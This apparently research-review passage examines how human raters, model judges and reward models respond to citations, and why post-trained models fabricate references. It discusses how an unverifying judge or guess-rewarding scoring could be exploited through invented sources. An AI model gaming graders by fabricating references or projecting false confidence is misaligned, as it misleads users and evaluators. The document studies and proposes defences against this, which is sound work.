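Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, let visitors to a public website put their own questions to two anonymous search assistants and vote for the better answer. Between March and May 2025, they collected 12,652 votes on 13 models. They then estimated how the number of citations related to the votes, with a model of the form

P(A beats B) = σ(a − b + γz)

where a and b are the strengths of the two assistants, z is the standardised difference in how many citations their answers contain, and γ shows how closely that difference goes with the votes. They estimated γ at 0.209. Between two equally strong assistants, an answer that is one unit ahead on this scale would therefore win about 55% of the time.

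For about 800 conversations, they also had a language model compare the cited pages with the claims. Answers with more supporting citations did better, but so did answers with more irrelevant ones, by almost the same amount. Contradicting citations made no significant difference.

*SciArena* (2025) describes a similar site for scientific questions. The site's first 20,832 votes came from 102 researchers, who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of training. The table compares the coefficients from the two sites.

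| Feature of the answer | Public website | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (includes contradicting ones) |
| Length | 0.33 | 0.141 |

The researchers hardly favoured longer reference lists, and they marked answers down for citations that didn't support the text. So not all raters favour citations regardless of whether they support the text. The two groups differed in expertise, training and the questions they asked, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these made the researchers more careful.

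These votes are also weak evidence that citations cause an answer to win, as Miroyan and colleagues acknowledge. An assistant that reads more pages may both write a better answer and cite more sources. Of two versions of one model on their site, the one with room for more search results won 63.9% of the time and the other 57.6%. Because the assistants had searched the web, the votes provide little evidence about references to works that don't exist.

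#### Repeated and distinct sources

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the researchers' votes and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. An answer with more citations was less likely to win, by 3.5 percentage points for each standard deviation. The difference probably comes from a second measure in their analysis, the diversity of the sources:

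diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites four papers once each has a diversity of 2. Citing each paper twice doubles the number of citations but leaves the diversity at 2. So when diversity is held fixed, extra citations are mostly repeats. The researchers preferred more diverse sources, by 1.8 points per standard deviation, so the result doesn't mean they wanted fewer works cited.

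A second set of 169 votes by annotators with PhD-level training showed the same pattern with larger effects (11.7 points for diversity and −6.5 for number). These annotators also penalised answers by 10.1 points when the numbered citations didn't match the reference list. They had access to the sources, unlike many people who rate chatbot answers.

Hou and colleagues kept only pairs in which both answers cite something. This excludes comparisons between an answer with a reference and one without, which matter most for how often models cite. They found only two datasets that met their needs, and note that many datasets that should contain citations don't. If general preference data also contain few citations, judges may seldom have had references to reward.

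#### No citation, one or five

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial of 303 people. Each participant asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each ChatGPT answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with no citations, one or five. Some participants saw citations linking to relevant pages, and others saw links to pages chosen at random from earlier participants' questions.

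People trusted answers with links significantly more than answers without, but five links raised trust no more than one did. If raters judged answers the same way, rewarding a model based on their ratings would make it cite sources more often but would do little to increase the number of sources per answer.

Participants could see a link's address by moving the mouse over it, but they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with links (9.8%). With so little checking, an invented source could pass for a real one.

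The evidence on irrelevant links is less clear. Participants trusted answers with random links less than answers with relevant ones. According to the abstract, they still trusted them more than answers without links, but the main text directly compares the two only for answers whose links people had checked. In that comparison, answers with random links averaged 7.55 and answers without links 7.73, which is not a significant difference. Participants also rated answers one at a time, and trusting an answer isn't quite the same as preferring it to another.

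In some tasks, a preference for more references is reasonable. *OmniScientist* (2025) reports that evaluators of literature reviews consistently favoured those with more citations, and calls this a visual bias. But one of its examples is a review with only five references, which it says is far too few, so an evaluator who marks that review down is judging the quality of the work and not just its appearance.

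### What model judges prefer

Developers often use language models in place of human judges. Hou and colleagues gave the researchers' pairs to four such models, of which only Skywork-Critic was trained as a reward model. The figures are changes in the chance of winning, in percentage points per standard deviation.

| Judge | More diverse sources | More citations |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 |
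| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5 | −2.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2 | not significant |
| Qwen3-30B | +6.2 | not significant |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | +7.0 | −12.8 |

All four models favoured diverse sources more strongly than people did. None significantly favoured more citations, and Skywork, the trained reward model, strongly disfavoured them. Training against a judge like Skywork might therefore teach a model to spread its citations over more works without repeating any. That could still encourage the model to invent sources, since once it runs out of works it remembers, it can add another only by making one up.

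To see whether these judges notice bad references, the researchers damaged only the reference list of one answer in each pair. Scrambled titles, future years and wrong past years all made the judges less likely to choose the answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Swapping the web addresses between entries had a much smaller effect (2.0 to 4.0 points), which was significant for only two judges.

The judges therefore do react to damaged references. However, they all penalised a wrong past year more than a future year, which is odd if they were assessing whether the reference could be real. They couldn't look anything up, and an invented reference with a fluent title and a plausible year has no visible damage.

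#### Adding references to an answer

A more direct test is to add references to an answer and see whether its score rises. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) reports that Chen and colleagues (2024) found an authority bias in which model judges treat references as a sign of quality, whether or not they are relevant. Its own attempt to exploit this bias, by appending real references on the general subject to each answer, failed. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, often labelled the references unnecessary and lowered the score. References that support particular sentences might do better, since a list at the end is fairly conspicuous.

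The result of such a test depends on what else changes besides the reference. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) has a model invent a book reference with an author, a year, a title on the right topic and a page number, and leaves the answer itself unchanged. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) adds one or two invented studies to a wrong answer, but it also adds academic jargon and rewrites the correct answer to sound casual or hesitant. A judge that picks the wrong answer may therefore have been swayed by the tone.

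Other evidence suggests that citations can make a model less likely to accept a claim. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, gave seven models true and false claims, with and without citations. Adding a fabricated citation to a true claim raised the models' error rates by 3 to 22 percentage points. On false claims, fabricated citations lowered the error rates of Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini by about 7 to 14 points, but slightly raised those of three other models. The models were assessing claims rather than choosing between answers, but the result makes it risky to assume that a model judge will reward every citation.

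Reward models do favour other surface features. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models on pairs of answers made to isolate one feature at a time. The models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the wordier one 60.1% of the time. A reference list adds structure and length, so it could raise an answer's score even if the model gave no weight to the sources themselves.

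### A judge that sees only the references

Naboulsi built a preference model to test whether a judge who never checks sources would favour post-trained models. Its inputs are four features of an answer: the number of citations, how closely they follow a standard format, and how often they contain plausible author names and plausible venues. It is given no information about whether the cited works exist.

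He trained it on 14,400 Tülu 3 answers, half of them from post-trained checkpoints. He tested it on 3,600 pairs of OLMo 2 answers, one from the base model and one from the final assistant. It ranked the assistant's answer higher in 85.8% of pairs, with ties counted as half.

The two models' citing rates explain almost all of this figure. The assistant cited in 76.3% of its answers and the base model in 5.3%. A judge who preferred any answer with a citation to any answer without one, and was otherwise indifferent, would choose the assistant at a rate of

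½ + ½ × (76.3% − 5.3%) = 85.5%

The preference model therefore did hardly better than this simple rule.

When Naboulsi compared only pairs with equal numbers of citations, the preference fell to 51.6%. He concludes that the judge rewards quantity and that plausible-looking details add almost nothing. The first conclusion is well supported, but this comparison is poor evidence for the second. Of the 904 pairs, 856 were ties, and in most of those neither answer can have cited anything, so the judge had no citations to compare. The assistant won 38 of the other 48.

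A second comparison gives him better support. He also paired OLMo 2's SFT answers with its DPO answers. In the 1,882 pairs with equal numbers of citations, the preference was 50.4%, so the judge favoured neither checkpoint overall. Both answers must have cited something in at least 1,000 of these pairs, because the DPO checkpoint left out citations in only about 860 answers.

This experiment shows that a reward for the number of sources would favour the post-trained models, which also fabricate more. It doesn't show that any real reward favoured them, because Naboulsi built the judge after the checkpoints existed and no developer used it to train them. The judge also seems to have learned from labels that marked which answers came from post-trained models. If so, it learned what distinguishes the two groups, and its "preference" measures how different they are.

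Testing the rewards that developers used would be more informative. Researchers could run the public Tülu 3 reward model on answers with real references, on the same answers with the references deleted, and on copies with invented references instead. If it scored answers with real and invented references equally, and those without references lower, a model could exploit it by inventing sources.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

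Training can sustain invented references even if raters and reward models don't favour references. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that training and testing reward a model for guessing when it should express uncertainty.

Their argument begins with the base model, which will produce some false statements of any kind it can't distinguish from facts. References are a good example, because a title's form doesn't show whether the paper exists. Post-training could teach the model to hold back when it is unsure, but the usual scoring doesn't reward this.

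Suppose a model is asked on a test which study identified the enzyme that makes onions irritating, and it has a probability p of naming the right one. If the test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, guessing earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so the model scores higher on average by guessing, even if p is only 5%.

If a wrong answer costs k points, guessing is worth

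p − (1 − p)k

which is above zero only when p is greater than k / (1 + k). With a penalty of one point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of three points, only if it is more than 75% sure.

Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the main existing benchmarks, because a few extra tests for hallucination wouldn't outweigh all the tests that reward guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely used benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and IFEval. It also argues that human annotators often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, which would build the same incentive into preference training.

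This explains why models invent sources better than it explains why they cite sources unprompted. A model loses the point if it leaves out a source the question asks for. But a correct answer to an ordinary question about onions earns full marks without a reference, so adding one would raise the score only if the judge also favoured references. Naboulsi points out that Kalai and colleagues name both the model's lack of knowledge and its incentive to guess as contributors, but don't separate the two by experiment.

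### Whether a model could tell when it is inventing

A penalty for invented sources would work best if the model had an internal sign that a reference is doubtful. Naboulsi looked for one with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations. He had planned to test a 70-billion-parameter model but lacked the computing power, so he used a compressed copy of Tülu 3 8B.

He measured success by AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen fabricated citation a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

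The first probe, trained to separate true from false general statements, scored 0.947 on that task but only 0.434 on citations. Retraining it 20 times on shuffled labels gave scores from 0.398 to 0.625, so 0.434 is no different from chance. The signal the probe learned for false general statements therefore doesn't identify fabricated citations in this model.

He trained a second probe on half of the model's 4,587 citations and tested it on the other half, which came from different questions. It scored 0.886, so the activations do contain information that correlates with fabrication. To check that the probe wasn't merely detecting hard questions, he measured each question's difficulty by how often the base model cited anything in reply. That measure predicted fabrication with an AUROC of about 0.5.

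That check is fairly weak because each question had only four base-model answers, and how often a base model cites is a poor guide to whether it could recall the right work. The probe could also have learned other differences. Any source cited for an unanswerable question is fabricated, so a probe that detected those questions would classify many citations correctly. Fabrication also varied by field, so detecting court citations would help too. Testing the probe on obscure works within a single field would rule out both shortcuts.

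Naboulsi cautions that the result doesn't show the model knows a citation is fake. A classifier can find a pattern that the model never uses. The pattern might also reflect familiarity, with the names in a real reference producing a stronger signal than an invented combination. Because the probe was trained on the verdicts of the lookup and the automated judge, it also partly predicts their mistakes.

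If the signal is real, training might teach a model to act on it by leaving out doubtful references. These models were already somewhat selective when the prompt permitted uncertainty.

### A duty to cite and a duty to be honest

Developers also publish standards for how their models should behave, and some of these could discourage citing. Honesty standards forbid a model from inventing sources, and calibration standards require its confidence to match how likely it is to be right.

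A search assistant can meet all three by linking to a page that supports its claim, but an assistant that cites from memory often has to choose between them. If Naboulsi's fabrication rates for post-trained models are roughly right, a well-calibrated model of that kind would leave out many of its references or say it wasn't sure of them.

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, which describe how the companies want their models to behave, have emphasised honesty and calibration. In the first version of the Model Spec, from 2024, OpenAI ranked giving no answer above giving a confident wrong one, and versions from 2025 still included an instruction to express uncertainty. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to acknowledge when it doesn't know something and not to convey more confidence than it has. Neither company seems to have made references a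 general requirement for factual answers in these versions. A model that followed these documents closely would cite from memory only when it was fairly sure of the source.

Ando and Harada argue that a model should cite sources for the most important information, because too few citations make an answer hard to verify and too many can make it less satisfying and less efficient to read.

These documents are better evidence of what developers want than of what their training rewarded. A grader told to reward honesty but unable to look up a reference may well take it as a sign that the answer is sound. A standard meant to discourage invention could then reward it. Hou and colleagues suggest giving model judges access to the cited documents, and giving both people and models clear criteria for assessing citations. Developers could test their own graders fairly easily by having them score three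 versions of the same answer: one with a real reference, one with an invented reference, and one in which the model admits it can't recall a source.
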